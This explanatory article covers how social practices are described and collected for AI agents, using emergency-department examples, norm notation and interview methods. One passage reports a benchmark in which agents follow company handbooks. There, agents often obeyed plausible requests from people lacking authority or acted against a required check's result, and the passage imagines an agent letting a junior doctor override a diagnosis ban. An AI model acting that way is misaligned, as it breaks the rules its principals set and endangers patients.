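# Obtaining and learning social practices for AI systems

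## What a social practice is and where a description of one can come from

A social practice is a shared, routine way of doing something, together with what the people involved expect of each other and what their actions mean to them. Examples include taking children to school, giving a lecture, holding a meeting and receiving a patient in an emergency department. The idea comes from practice theory, a branch of sociology and anthropology that grew out of the work of Pierre Bourdieu and Anthony Giddens in the 1970s and 1980s. Computer scientists borrowed it for agents, which are software systems that choose and take actions towards a goal. An agent that works among people needs some account of their existing routines to fit in. Such an account, written or formal, is called a practice description. It can come from the people who do the work, from watching them, from an organisation's records,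 or from practices the system already has.

### Materials, meanings and competences

Sociologists define practices in more than one way. In 2002 Andreas Reckwitz listed bodily activities, mental activities, things and their use, and background knowledge, including understanding, know-how, emotion and motivation. As Magaudda and Mora recount in *The Contamination of Practices* (2019), Elizabeth Shove and her colleagues later used just three elements: materials (things, technologies and other physical entities), competences (skills and know-how), and meanings (the ideas and symbols that go with the activity).

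*Putting practice into policy* (Shove, 2012) describes daily showering as a combination of running hot water and bathrooms (materials), ideas of freshness and invigoration (meanings), and taken-for-granted personal care skills (competences). If one element changes, so does the practice. In 1950s Berlin, horse-drawn carriages still commonly delivered cement and gravel, according to *O the practices, they are a-changin* (Schönian and Laube, 2013). Driving a motor vehicle with a hydraulic lift required different skills and a different understanding of the job. A description of a practice can therefore go out of date when the equipment changes, even if the rules stay the same. An AI system is itself new equipment, so introducing it may change the practice its designers described.

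Shove also separates a practice from any single performance of it. Football exists between matches, though it would disappear if nobody played. Each occasion on which people carry out a practice is an instance, and a description has to hold for instances that nobody has watched. *Social Practices* (Frank Dignum, 2022), which turns the sociology into formal logic, requires every instance of a practice to have the same roles, norms and plan pattern. The plan pattern is the usual order of stages, each with its goal, and it leaves the detailed actions open. On the school run, the children have to be in the car before the parent drives off, but the route depends on the traffic and they can talk about anything.

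Dignum keeps the three elements and stretches one of them. For Shove, competence means skill. In Dignum's version it also covers the activities that people in the practice can expect of each other. Two lines summarise what the practice then does for someone taking part:

Perceive(resources) ⇒ Expect(activities) ∧ Expect(competencies)

Done(activities) ⇒ physical(postconditions) ∧ social(postconditions)

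An agent that recognises the setting (coats, school bags and a car at half past eight) may expect the usual activities and assume that the people present can perform them. Once the activities are over, it may assume that the children are at school (a physical result) and that they have shown the teacher respect by arriving on time (a social result). The respect is not directly visible but follows from a counts-as rule, which gives an action its social meaning in a context. For example, filling in a ballot counts as voting.

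This stress on mutual expectation narrows the concept. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, insist that a social practice always involves some direct interaction between people, so they exclude doing the laundry alone, which other writers include. Their definition would also exclude Shove's example of showering. The narrower sense is the useful one for an agent that works beside people, because the hard part is working out what those people will do and what they expect in return.

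### Norms, conventions, scripts and protocols

A norm is a rule about what someone in a given role must, may or must not do in a given condition. For example, a driver must stop at a red light. This rule covers one action, but not why the driver is travelling or what they will do next. Practices usually include norms (everyone in the car wears a seat belt on the school run), but they also include many actions that nobody is required to take.

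A convention solves a coordination problem. Walking on the right of a crowded pavement helps only because others do the same. Mellema and colleagues take their definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A pattern of behaviour is a convention in a population if it is common knowledge there that, in a certain recurring situation, everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. A social practice need not meet the last of these conditions or be the best way to coordinate. In Dignum's example, an audience sits down on seeing chairs in rows, although people could listen to the talk standing, as they often do outdoors.

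Conventions, norms and practices differ in what happens when somebody departs from them. A person who walks on the left bumps into people, so the penalty comes from the situation itself. A person who stops in the middle of the street to greet a friend may suffer no such inconvenience, but passers-by may tell them to move aside. This is a sanction, which is any response that penalises a breach of a norm, from a reprimand to silence. Departing from a practice may bring no penalty. Mellema and colleagues expect the other participants to adapt, switch to a different practice or carry on without one. An agent therefore needs to know which kind of pattern it is looking at before it reacts to unexpected behaviour. The boundaries between the three are not sharp, though. Keeping right could begin as a practice, become a convention because it prevents collisions, and then become a norm that people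 follow even on an empty street at night. Mellema and colleagues offer this as conceptual analysis, without data on real pedestrians.

A script is an outline of a familiar situation with slots to fill in. One script for going to work is to get into the car, drive there and park. It includes no alternative for exceptionally bad weather. The practice of going to work also includes other means of transport, the timing and the state of the traffic, so a person can use it to decide to take the train or stay at home. Dignum accepts "flexible script" as a fair description of a practice, but adds that ordinary scripts don't include the social meaning of the actions in them.

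A fixed protocol specifies the permitted moves and their effects. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, give the example of software agents that represent delivery trucks and bid for each new package. Each agent uses its truck's current position and planned route to calculate what the delivery would cost, and the lowest bid wins. The protocol works without any account of roles, customs or what a bid means to the bidder.

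A protocol is enough for a job like the truck auction, and writing a practice description for it would be wasted effort. Dignum makes the same point about agents that designers build for a specific purpose and run in a stable environment, and notes that a practice becomes a protocol once its plan pattern specifies every action and its intended effect. A protocol is no longer enough when people take part or the environment keeps changing. Cranefield and Dignum (2019) observe that people do not follow fixed protocols in their daily dealings. Planning everything from first principles does not scale either, because the agent's plans would have to allow for every possible human reaction. A practice lies between these extremes, since it describes what normally happens and leaves room for other behaviour.

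### Receiving a patient in an emergency department

*Querying Social Practices in Hospital Context* (Larsen, Dignum and colleagues, 2018) describes a scenario in which a man arrives at an emergency department with a very bad headache. He is not critically ill, but the doctor fears he could get worse and wants a specialist's opinion. The specialists already have scheduled patients, so somebody has to fit him in.

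The practice starts when an acute patient arrives and ends when that patient has a treatment plan. A check-up comes first, then a second opinion, either at once or after a planned wait. Acute patients have priority. Junior doctors may not give a diagnosis. A junior doctor who needs a specialist waits for one to become available, while a senior doctor finds one. The consultation serves both to diagnose the patient and to teach the junior doctor, so it means different things to different participants.

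Larsen and colleagues constructed a scenario to illustrate a formal notation. In it, a man with a headache needs to see a specialist. A junior doctor files a request through the formal channels and waits. A senior doctor knows that there is usually a specialist whose next appointment is with a patient who is otherwise doing fine, and telephones that specialist, who sees the man directly. The scheduled patient then waits past the appointed time and may complain. Larsen and colleagues rank neither approach above the other, because each satisfies some patients and not others. The scenario is good evidence of what a description of a social practice can include, but it involved no fieldwork, so it is not evidence of how any particular hospital works.

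### What an agent gains from knowing the practice

Dignum explains the benefit using the example of Fred, a father on the school run. Fred does not plan for everything his children might do, because he can assume that they will behave as usual and bring their bags. The practice has a stage at which the children and bags are ready, so he knows when to check and can notice a missing bag. If his car will not start, he looks for something else that can carry five people to school, such as his partner's car.

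The same reasoning applies to an imaginary agent that helps arrange consultations in the emergency department. It can predict that a junior doctor will need a second opinion and check the specialists' schedules before anyone asks. It can notice that an acute patient has had a check-up but nobody has requested a specialist yet. If the usual specialist is busy, it can propose another. It will not propose that the junior doctor make the diagnosis, even though that would be quickest, because the practice forbids it. An agent given only the goal of getting the patient diagnosed would rate that option as highly as any other.

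Shared expectations also help with timing. *Integrating Social Practice Theory in Agent-Based Models* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2020) describes a colleague who comes into an office, sees someone reading, and saves her question for the coffee break at 10.30. She knows from her own practice that reading is work, that work promotes productivity, and that the break is at 10.30, and she assumes the reader believes all this too. An agent with questions for a doctor could wait to ask them for the same reasons.

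All of these are worked examples that show the reasoning is possible, but they don't measure how much a practice description improves an agent's performance. Dignum calls the work on implemented systems so far "very preliminary".

Agents built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text, may need such a description even though their training text includes a great deal about hospitals. Dignum and Dignum argue that most current agents have no explicit model of roles and norms, and that the importance of a norm becomes apparent when people decide to break it. For example, everyone accepts that a man will speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. Such violations are rare and take many forms, which makes them hard to learn even from very large amounts of data. Dignum and Dignum argue this from general considerations and report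 no experiment, and a claim about what models cannot learn from data is risky to rely on. A plainer reason to want a description is that a model is unlikely to find local knowledge in any published text, such as which specialist in a given hospital will take a call from the emergency department and which appointments can be postponed.

### Four places to look

In Dignum's experience, it is "actually relatively simple" to obtain practices from a system's intended users, who can describe the components easily and precisely when asked. He says this in a single paragraph near the end of the 2022 paper, in response to the objection that practices have many interwoven parts and so might be hard to describe for a real system. Descriptions can also come from watching people carry out a practice and, in formal organisations, partly from documents. Once there is a stock of generic practices, described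 broadly enough to adapt to many settings, an AI system can learn new practices from those.

In the emergency department, the four sources would probably yield different information. A senior doctor could explain why a telephone call works better than a form. An observer would see how often the calls happen and who makes them. The hospital's records would contain the formal requests and perhaps a moved appointment, but quite possibly no record of the call that moved it. A generic practice of consulting a busy expert would supply the stages but not the names.

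The proposal is sensible as a plan of work but weak as a finding, because it rests on one researcher's experience. The paragraph does not specify how many users he asked, which practices he asked about, or whether anyone compared their answers with what they did. Dignum acknowledges that the paper specifies no methodology for obtaining practices, and he leaves a generally usable tool for learning them to future work. The formal part of the paper takes practices as given and fixed. The boldest of the four claims, that people describe their practices easily and precisely, can be checked against existing research on how well people report their own work.

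### The written procedure and the actual work

Anyone collecting a description of a work practice has to choose between the documented procedure, which is set out in the organisation's manuals and policies, and what people actually do, which may differ. Dignum reports that the designers of Brahms, a platform for simulating work practices, model what employees do instead of the official plans, because a gap between the two can lead to unforeseen results and make the plans useless.

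In the hospital scenario, the formal request is the documented procedure. The senior doctor's call is a workaround, a regular departure from it that lets people get the work done. According to Larsen and colleagues, young doctors value the formal route because they assume it serves efficiency and patient care, while experienced doctors often care less for formalities and do not consider the delay to other patients. An agent that had learned only from the manual would put the man with the headache in the queue and might report the telephone call as an error. If it had learned only from watching senior doctors, it might ring a specialist for every patient, which would delay the people with appointments.

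A usable description of a practice records both the documented procedure and the actual work, and keeps them apart. Manuals describe the procedure and observation shows the work, but a doctor asked "What happens when a patient needs a specialist?" may describe either without saying which. The interviewer therefore has to ask what the rules require, and then what happened the last time a patient needed one.

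## What a usable description must contain

The interviewer's two questions produce two kinds of answer, and a description needs a field for each. The template in Dignum's formalisation has one field for norms and another for strategies. A strategy is what the other participants expect someone to do in a given situation, whether or not any rule requires it. For example, a hospital rule requiring a written request would be a norm, while the senior doctor's telephone call is a strategy. The template has fifteen fields in four blocks: context, meaning, expectations and activities. Larsen and colleagues filled in most of them for the emergency department.

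### The template, filled in for the emergency department

The context block contains roles, actors, resources, affordances and places. Larsen and colleagues list junior doctors, senior doctors, acute patients and scheduled patients as roles. They include no specialist role, so an agent could learn from their description that a junior doctor waits for a specialist, but not what a specialist may do or is likely to agree to. The actors are the people who play the roles on one occasion. The resources include rooms and the scheduling system. The places are the emergency ward, the MRI room where specialists make their diagnoses, and the whole hospital.

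An affordance is a use that an object allows in a given setting. In Dignum's example, a sweater can sometimes replace a coat because it also gives warmth. Larsen and colleagues include no entry for affordances, though one could be useful in a hospital. A doctor can ask for a consultation by telephone or through a scheduling system, so an agent with this information can suggest the telephone when the system is down.

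The meaning block covers purposes, values and counts-as rules. The consultation has two purposes, diagnosis and teaching. As for values, tending patients promotes learning, a diagnosis promotes patients' awareness of their condition, and a long stay demotes timeliness. Larsen and colleagues give no counts-as rule, but a likely one is that a senior doctor's telephone call counts as a request for a consultation. Without that rule, an agent would notice the call but conclude that nobody had asked for a specialist.

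Most of the scenario belongs in the expectations block, which contains the plan pattern, the norms, the strategies and the practice's start and end conditions. The activities block lists possible actions (waiting, telephoning, stating a diagnosis) and the competences that participants assume in each other. For the competences, Larsen and colleagues write only that doctors have medical expertise and that patients can wait. By this description, a junior doctor is competent to diagnose the patient, and only the norm forbids it.

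### Stages, norms and meanings in notation

In Dignum's logic, each stage of a plan pattern pairs an action with the goal it is for. A semicolon means "and then", a plus sign means "or", and an ampersand joins stages that happen in parallel. The pattern for the emergency department is:

arrive ; check-up ; ( second opinion + ( plan second opinion ; wait ; second opinion ) )

Larsen and colleagues give these stages without goals. Plausible goals would be a registered patient, a known level of urgency, an agreed time, a free specialist and a diagnosis. These goals are worth collecting for the same reason that Fred needed to know what each stage of the school run was for. Dignum does not specify how detailed the stages should be. Larger stages leave people more freedom but make their behaviour harder to predict.

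Under Dignum's definition, a result is a goal only if everyone present believes that the person is acting to achieve it, and believes that the others believe this too. If the patient does not know that the junior doctor is there to learn, then learning is not a purpose of the consultation, even if every doctor would say that it is.

For norms and strategies, Dignum uses the ADICO grammar, which Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. The letters stand for attribute (who), deontic (must, may or must not), aim (the action), condition (when) and "or else" (the sanction). As Dignum (2018), in *Interactions as Social Practices*, explains, a strategy has only the attribute, aim and condition. A norm adds the deontic, and what Crawford and Ostrom call a rule also has a sanction. In the emergency department:

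- Strategy: a senior doctor (A) telephones a specialist (I) when a patient needs a diagnosis (C).
- Norm: a junior doctor (A) must (D) give priority to a patient (I) who is acute (C).
- Norm with an invented sanction: the same, or else the doctor must explain the delay in writing (O).

Filling in the letters shows where an answer is vague. In Larsen and colleagues' informal version, acute patients must have priority, but it is unclear who must give it to them. Their formal version applies only to junior doctors. Somebody would have to ask the hospital whether the rule also applies to senior doctors.

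The logical form of an obligation is O(role, condition, action, sanction). Anyone who plays the role and believes that the condition holds must perform the action, and anyone who fails to must carry out the sanction. The sanction is therefore something the offender does, such as writing an explanation, so the form cannot represent a reprimand or cold silence from a colleague. It also cannot express a deadline such as "within an hour", because the action is due as soon as the condition holds. Dignum describes this version as a placeholder for more complex ones.

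A counts-as rule names a context, a role and two actions:

countsas( emergency department, senior doctor: telephone a specialist, request a consultation )

If a rule says that a senior doctor's telephone call counts as requesting a consultation, the call has all the consequences of a request, and everyone involved believes that it does. A senior doctor who has a duty to request a consultation can therefore fulfil it by calling. The call also interrupts the specialist, so the two actions are not equivalent. Because the rule specifies the caller's role, the same call from a junior doctor may count only as a question.

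Values rank situations. An action promotes a value if it leads to a situation that ranks higher on that value, and demotes it if it leads to one that ranks lower. The ranking can leave some pairs of situations unranked. For example, when a senior doctor's call gets an acute patient seen sooner but keeps a scheduled patient waiting, timeliness improves for one and worsens for the other. Unless somebody decides how to rank the two situations, the call neither promotes nor demotes timeliness, which hides a conflict that a hospital manager would want to know about.

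### Building a general practice from instances

This notation describes a single instance, with particular people on a particular day. Dignum's Definition 33 builds the general practice by comparing instances field by field. The roles, plan pattern, norms, strategies and competences must be identical in every instance, and if somebody plays a role in one instance, somebody must play it in all of them. Objects may differ as long as they allow the same actions. The general practice collects every purpose, value and counts-as rule found in any instance, but some of each must be common to all instances. The printed formulas for values and counts-as rules repeat the overlap condition for purposes, apparently by mistake. Start conditions, end conditions and possible actions need not overlap, and the general practice includes all of them.

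Suppose a man with a headache arrives by ambulance on Monday. A doctor gives him a check-up and telephones a neurologist, who sees him at once and explains the case to the doctor. On Tuesday a woman with chest pain walks in. The doctor gives her a check-up and books a cardiologist through the scheduling system, and she waits an hour. The two visits follow different branches of the same plan pattern. Diagnosis is the common core of their purposes, though Monday's visit also has learning as a purpose. If the other fields also meet their conditions, the visits count as one practice, which starts when an ambulance arrives or a patient walks in, and in which doctors may telephone a specialist or book one.

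On Wednesday an unconscious patient arrives while a surgeon is standing at the door, and the surgeon takes over immediately, without a check-up. Every branch of the ordinary days' pattern includes a check-up, so Wednesday's pattern is different, and the three days together have no general practice under Definition 33. This would still be true with two thousand ordinary days instead of two.

The person compiling the description can leave Wednesday out, treat it as a separate practice, or add a branch without a check-up. Adding a branch for every exception produces a pattern that permits almost anything and predicts very little. This happens because the logic has no probabilities, so the compiler cannot use it to record that doctors skip the check-up once a year. Dignum acknowledges that people repeat the more successful sequences most often, and suggests adding probabilities to the logic or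 handling them in a separate model.

Breaches of norms are easier to accommodate than differences in norms. If a junior doctor gives a diagnosis on Thursday despite the hospital's ban, the ban was still in force, so Thursday's instance can stay in the set. If the hospital lifts the ban at night, a night-time instance has different norms and cannot stay. An observer would see a junior doctor giving a diagnosis on both occasions and would have to ask whether the ban was in force.

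Larsen and colleagues handle regular variation by giving a general practice several concrete versions. Their practice of consulting on an emergency patient has separate versions for junior and senior doctors, and others for whether the scheduled patients wait, get a new appointment or receive compensation. This works when the variation depends on something known in advance, such as the doctor's seniority, but not when it depends on chance, such as a surgeon happening to be at the door.

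### Three checks on a finished description

Dignum defines three properties that a description should have but that the logic does not guarantee. A practice is feasible if at least one route from start to end follows the plan pattern and someone is able to perform each action on it. Being able to perform an action requires both the skill and a situation that allows it, so a cardiologist who is asleep at home is not able to examine the patient.

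A practice is normative if it is feasible and at least one route breaks no norm that is in force. Suppose the only doctor on a given night is a junior one and the practice has to end with a diagnosis. The practice is feasible, since Larsen and colleagues credit all doctors with medical expertise, but it is not normative, because the junior doctor is not allowed to give the diagnosis.

The third property, completeness, has a narrow meaning here. A practice is complete if it is feasible and every social goal in its plan pattern is achieved either directly by an action or through a counts-as rule. Suppose the goal of one stage is that a specialist has accepted responsibility for the patient. Unless the description includes an action that transfers responsibility, or a rule such as "saying 'send him up' counts as accepting the patient", the practice is incomplete. The participants may then disagree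 about who is in charge, because they can't see responsibility being transferred.

All three checks compare parts of the description with each other, so a description of an imaginary hospital could pass them. Only tests against real behaviour can show that a description is true. Failing a check is more informative than passing one. Dignum points out that real practices must be feasible, because people carry them out. If a description of a working emergency department is not feasible, then it is missing an action, a person or a resource. If it is feasible but not normative, the compiler may have missed an exception to a norm, or the staff may be unable to do their jobs without breaking the rules.

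### Other formats: SoPrA, landmarks and plain language

Other formats give up parts of Dignum's template to gain something else. *Modelling Agents Endowed with Social Practices* (Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker, 2018) presents SoPrA, a model for simulating people's routines. SoPrA arranges activities in a tree. Commuting, for example, divides into commuting by car and commuting without one, and commuting by car consists of taking the children to school and driving to work. Each activity is linked to the places, objects and people that trigger it by habit and to the values it serves, and every link has a numerical strength. The strength of a broader activity's link to a value is the average for the activities below it. If the activities below getting a specialist were telephoning one, with a link of 0.9 to timeliness, and filing a form, with a link of 0.3, then getting a specialist would have a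 link of 0.6.

SoPrA represents disagreement well. For each view of an activity, an agent has one number for how strongly it holds that view and another for how strongly it believes others do. In the commuting example, Alice's own belief in a certain view of driving to work is 0.1, but she puts other people's at 0.8. A junior and a senior doctor could differ in the same way about telephoning. An unusual opinion can destroy the general practice under Definition 33, but it would not do so in SoPrA. However, the basic model omits norms, competences and affordances. It also does not order the parts of an activity, so it cannot represent that the check-up comes before the second opinion.

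Mercuur (2021), in *Simulating Human Routines*, describes an extended version of the model, with competences, affordances and strategies, for an emergency department. The modellers gathered their material on a half-day tour of Herlev Hospital in Denmark, led by head nurses, and in a few hours of watching staff and asking questions. They listed five properties that a department might want and used an automatic reasoner to check them. The reasoner found that the overall head nurse could cover for the secretary, but that the head nurse of a team lacked a necessary competence. It found no clashes over equipment. Two properties could not be expressed in the model. It cannot represent obligation, so it could not include the rule that nurses should follow the head nurse's directions, and it cannot represent time, so it could not include the requirement that patients stay no longer than necessary.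 The findings are about the model, and Mercuur presents them as a proof of concept. They show that a visit this short can provide enough material for a reasoner to work on, but not enough to make its answers trustworthy.

*Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (Cranefield and Dignum, 2019) represents practices for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which choose among ready-made plans according to their beliefs and goals. Each practice has a list of conditions for starting and a set of landmarks, which are situations to reach. Each landmark has a goal, an action, the name of whoever performs it, and the landmarks that must come first. In the paper's example, a care robot's morning routine has four landmarks: the patient is awake, then he has taken his pills and has his coffee, and then he reads the newspaper with the robot.

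This format is easy to run. The description includes making the coffee but not serving it, and the robot finds the missing action among its own plans. The patient reads for 40 units of time when the robot uses the practice and opens the curtains, and for 20 when it lacks the practice and shakes him awake, which puts him in a bad mood. Cranefield and Dignum programmed the patient's reactions themselves, so the simulation shows that the mechanism works but not that real patients would benefit.

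The implemented version has no norms, values or counts-as rules. It supports one action per landmark, and when several practices fit the situation, it takes the first on the list instead of working out which one is under way. A practice ends only when every landmark has been reached, so the emergency department's choice between an immediate and a planned second opinion would have to be merged into a single landmark, "second opinion obtained", and the agent would lose the information that waiting is normal.

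For an agent built on an LLM, the easiest format is ordinary prose. Doctors can read and correct it, and it has room for every field in the template, including words such as "usually". However, agents may not follow it reliably. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. An agent passed a trial only if it did everything the handbook required and nothing it prohibited. The best of thirty model configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the leading ones passed fewer than 25%. Allowing one mistake per trial roughly doubled the best scores. Typically, agents failed by obeying a plausible request from somebody without the authority to make it, or by performing a required check and then acting against its result. An agent in the emergency department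 could easily make the same mistakes, for example by letting a junior doctor's urgent message override the ban on diagnosis. The median handbook was 37 pages long, while a description of one practice may fit on a page or two, so these results probably overstate the difficulty of following a single practice. They are more relevant to a hospital with hundreds of practices.

A description can combine formal structure with plain language. Gürcan and Challenger (2026), in *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, recommend role descriptions that an LLM can read as text but that have explicit fields for values, responsibilities, boundaries, norms and commitments. They argue that a bare role label is too abstract to guide behaviour, and that norm rules alone make duties explicit but handle style and open-ended variation poorly. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiment. *MANTRA* (2026) describes an automatic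 way to turn plain-language procedure manuals into tests that a computer can check against a record of the agent's actions, and reports 285 such tests in six domains. Panavas and colleagues mention other systems that turn policies into guards, which block a prohibited action before the agent takes it, but they do not consider such guards usable yet for handbooks as long as theirs.

It makes sense for a hospital to write the whole description in plain language under the template's headings, and to add a formal version of the few norms and orderings whose breach would do serious harm. A guard can stop an agent from passing on a junior doctor's diagnosis, but it can't check whether a scheduled patient felt respected.

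### Which source can fill which field

Purposes, values and social meanings are the hardest fields to fill by watching. An observer can infer a social result from an action only by already knowing the counts-as rule, for example that parents show respect by arriving at school on time. Records have the same limitation. A reader cannot tell from a log of waiting times whether a doctor kept a patient waiting out of indifference or to teach a colleague. The compiler has to ask people in more than one role about these fields, because the definitions depend on shared belief. The ratings below are inferred from what each field contains, not measured.

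| Field | Asking people | Watching them | Reading records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Good | Good, if duties are visible | Good for official roles |
| Actors | Good | Good | Good, where staff log in by name |
| Resources and places | Good | Good | Partial: equipment lists, room bookings |
| Affordances | Partial: people may forget substitutes | Good, especially when something breaks | Poor |
| Purposes | Good, if several roles answer | Poor: one action can serve several purposes | Partial: stated aims only |
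| Values | Best available, but answers may flatter | Poor | Poor: official values only |
| Counts-as rules | Best available | Poor without prior knowledge | Partial: formal acts such as signatures |
| Plan pattern | Good for the usual order | Good, with enough instances | Good for logged stages |
| Norms | Good | Partial: sanctions give clues | Good for written rules |
| Strategies | Partial: workarounds may be sensitive | Good | Poor for anything done by telephone |
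| Start and end conditions | Good | Good | Good, where the system records times |
| Possible actions | Partial: rare actions are easy to forget | Good for common actions | Partial: logged actions only |
| Competences | Good | Partial: visible only in use | Partial: qualifications, not skill |

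## Interviewing the people who do the work

Elicitation means getting knowledge from people by asking them, in interviews, surveys or exercises. It is the best available source for the values and social meanings in a practice description. It works better to ask about particular days at work and sort the answers into the template's fifteen fields afterwards than to ask about each field by name, because few doctors could answer "What are your counts-as rules?" The interviewer chooses people from every role, picks one bounded practice, asks about a recent occasion, fills in the template, and reads the result back to them.

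### People, boundaries and the last occasion

For the emergency department, the interviews should include junior and senior doctors, nurses, the secretary who registers arrivals, patients, and the specialists who take the calls. The specialists matter because they know when a call is welcome. Pfandler, Stefan and colleagues (2018), in *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams*, cite advice to put the same questions to at least three or four experts. They found no agreed test for who counts as an expert, so they looked for people recommended by their colleagues.

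It is worth interviewing a recent arrival in each role as well as experienced staff, because someone who has worked nowhere else may never notice a department's unwritten rules. In *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, Olin, Klinga and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 anaesthesia staff at three Finnish hospitals. One anaesthesiologist recalled noticing very quickly that the department always did things the same way, "like an unwritten law among the personnel", and finding this annoying at first. It is also worth interviewing people one at a time, since a junior doctor may not want to describe a workaround in front of the senior doctor who taught it.

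The interviewer needs to define where the practice starts and ends. Pfandler and colleagues studied an operation from preparation in the operating theatre to closing the wound, and gathered only basic information about what came before and after. The consultation in the emergency department runs from the patient's arrival to the treatment plan. Without such limits, a question like "How does this department work?" will produce fragments of dozens of practices.

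The first real question is about the last occasion: "Tell me about the last patient for whom you needed a specialist. What happened?" A general question tends to bring out the documented procedure, whereas asking about a particular patient helps people recall names, delays and telephone calls. Asking for the last occasion also stops people from choosing a dramatic or flattering one. The general questions come next: "Is that how it usually goes?" and "What do the rules require?" Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, used a similar order, from concrete experiences to feelings to general reflections. They took it from textbooks on interviewing and did not test it against other orders.

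### Questions for each field

The interviewer can then work through the template, returning to the same occasion each time. These questions are for a doctor in the emergency department:

| Field | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Roles | Who else took part? What could they do that you could not? |
| Start condition | What told you that this patient needed a specialist? |
| Plan pattern | What had to happen before you could call? What was that step for? |
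| Strategies | What did you expect the specialist to do when you called? What did the specialist expect of you? |
| Norms | Was there anything you were not allowed to do? Who would have objected, and how would you have known? |
| Exceptions | When did this last go differently? When would it be all right to skip that step? |
| Purposes | What was the consultation for? Would the patient give the same answer? |
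| Values | Who was better off because of the call, and who was worse off? |
| Counts-as rules | When did the patient become the specialist's responsibility? What did somebody say or do to make it so? |
| Affordances | What would you have done if the telephone had been out of order? |

Questions about social meaning need the most care, because people rarely think about meanings they share. Asking about objects and small actions helps. *Social Practices for Social Driven Conversations in Serious Games* (2022) models a conversation between a doctor and a patient, in which the colour of a coat usually indicates whether its wearer is a doctor, an assistant or a nurse. Asking "How would a patient know who you are?" could bring this out, while "What does your coat mean?" probably would not. The model also includes a norm that the doctor must give the patient full attention unless there is a sudden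 emergency, an exception that a doctor might leave out if asked only for the rule.

Finally, the interviewer writes up the answers in plain language and goes through them with the interviewee, then with somebody in another role. A good test is to follow the description step by step for a patient who did not come up in the interview, asking where it goes wrong. *Documenting SME Processes with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that does part of this job by drawing a process diagram from a worker's account and letting the worker correct it through further conversation. The demonstration covers a single equipment-maintenance scenario. Reading the description back corrects misunderstandings, but it is less help with things the interviewee never thought to mention.

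### Cognitive task analysis

Some of what a doctor knows is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot readily put into words. Cognitive task analysis is a family of more than a hundred methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide as they work. Pfandler and colleagues applied it to vertebroplasty, an operation of about half an hour in which a surgeon injects bone cement into a fractured vertebra. They wanted to build a simulator for training whole surgical teams, so they needed to know what surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists expect of each other.

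They worked in five stages. First, they read surgical handbooks and case reports and watched videos. Second, they identified the main tasks, the knowledge each required, and the points where one profession depended on another. Third, they observed ten operations and interviewed five surgeons, four nurses and four anaesthetists. They divided the operation into steps and sub-steps until an expert could divide them no further, and asked the same questions about every sub-step. Fourth, they sorted the notes and transcripts into one table per profession, and a panel of two psychologists, two computer scientists and a doctor agreed on what mattered. Fifth, they put the results into a form the simulator's builders could use.

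The questions covered the objective, who is responsible, what the person does, which decisions they make and on what basis, what they attend to, and what can go wrong. Pfandler and colleagues added communication and coordination to an existing list to cover the team. Their results for injecting the cement show why each role needs its own interview. Surgeons judge the cement partly by touch (it should feel like chewing gum), while nurses check that it curls instead of falling. The surgeon relies on the nurse to say how long ago the cement was mixed, and on the anaesthetist to speak up if the patient's vital signs change significantly. The anaesthetist listens to the pitch of the oxygen monitor, which the surgeons did not mention.

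When asked who was responsible for this sub-step, surgeons and nurses named the surgeon, and anaesthetists named the anaesthetist. They may have been thinking of different tasks. But a compiler who finds such a difference in an emergency department should ask about it, because a description is incomplete if it doesn't make clear who is in charge of the patient.

The study produced six steps with 20 to 22 sub-steps for each profession. Interviews averaged 47 to 61 minutes, depending on the profession, and took nearly twelve hours in total to cover a half-hour operation. Pfandler and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary interviews, so it is unclear how much of the detail came from the extra structure. They also didn't ask about some parts of a social practice, such as sanctions and counts-as rules.

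### How the hospital models got their practices

The social practice models of emergency departments draw on much less interviewing. Larsen and colleagues report no interviews for their scenario. In *Modelling the Social Practices of an Emergency Room*, Mercuur, Larsen and Dignum (2018) drew on the short visit to Herlev Hospital, where they asked "a few questions whenever possible". They do not list the questions or say how many people answered them.

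The visit revealed several departures from the documented procedure. Nurses are supposed to send samples for analysis, but the head nurse did it when many patients needed attention. The secretary is supposed to receive patients who arrive by transport, but the head nurse sometimes did this too and left a note so that the secretary could register them later. Only the first example includes the condition under which the head nurse steps in. Asking "When do you do that?" might have supplied the condition for the second.

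Mercuur and colleagues knew of no empirical study of the social practices in an emergency room, and they call for fuller research. None of this supports Dignum's remark that practices are relatively simple to obtain from a system's users. The hospital models were not a proper test of that remark, and the vertebroplasty study suggests that obtaining practices thoroughly takes many hours.

### Incidents, scenarios and comparisons

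When direct questions produce only generalities, the interviewer can give people something specific to think about. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues published in 1989, the interviewer asks someone, a doctor, for example, to recall an unusual incident, and they usually go over it several times. On the first pass, the doctor tells the story without interruption. On the second, the two of them put the events on a timeline and mark the points where the doctor could have acted differently. On the third, the interviewer asks about each of those points, with questions such as "What did you notice?", "What did you think was going on?" and "What else did you consider?" On the last, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as "What if the specialist had been in surgery?" or "What would a new doctor have done?"

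The method is good for finding the cues, exceptions and substitutes that a description of a practice needs. It is less good for finding the usual order of events, because people remember unusual incidents. It also depends on memory, and a doctor who knows how a case ended may remember the decision as more obvious than it was.

Scenario interviews start from a prepared case instead of a memory. Olin and colleagues had observed anaesthesia teams in earlier studies and used the data to draw two charts of who did what, minute by minute, one for a planned start of anaesthesia and one for an unexpected problem during an operation. The researchers asked each participant whether a similar situation arose in their own work, what thoughts or feelings it prompted, and what would help in handling it. When asked what would help, one participant wanted an experienced nurse as a partner, someone "who has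 already an idea of what is going to happen next". This answer describes what one role expects of another. The typical interview took only half an hour.

In the emergency department, an interviewer could show the case of the man with the headache to a junior doctor, a senior doctor and a specialist, and compare their answers. Comparing answers about remembered incidents is harder, since everyone remembers a different one. But people given a scenario may describe what they think they ought to do, and a badly chosen scenario will leave out whatever its writer did not know about.

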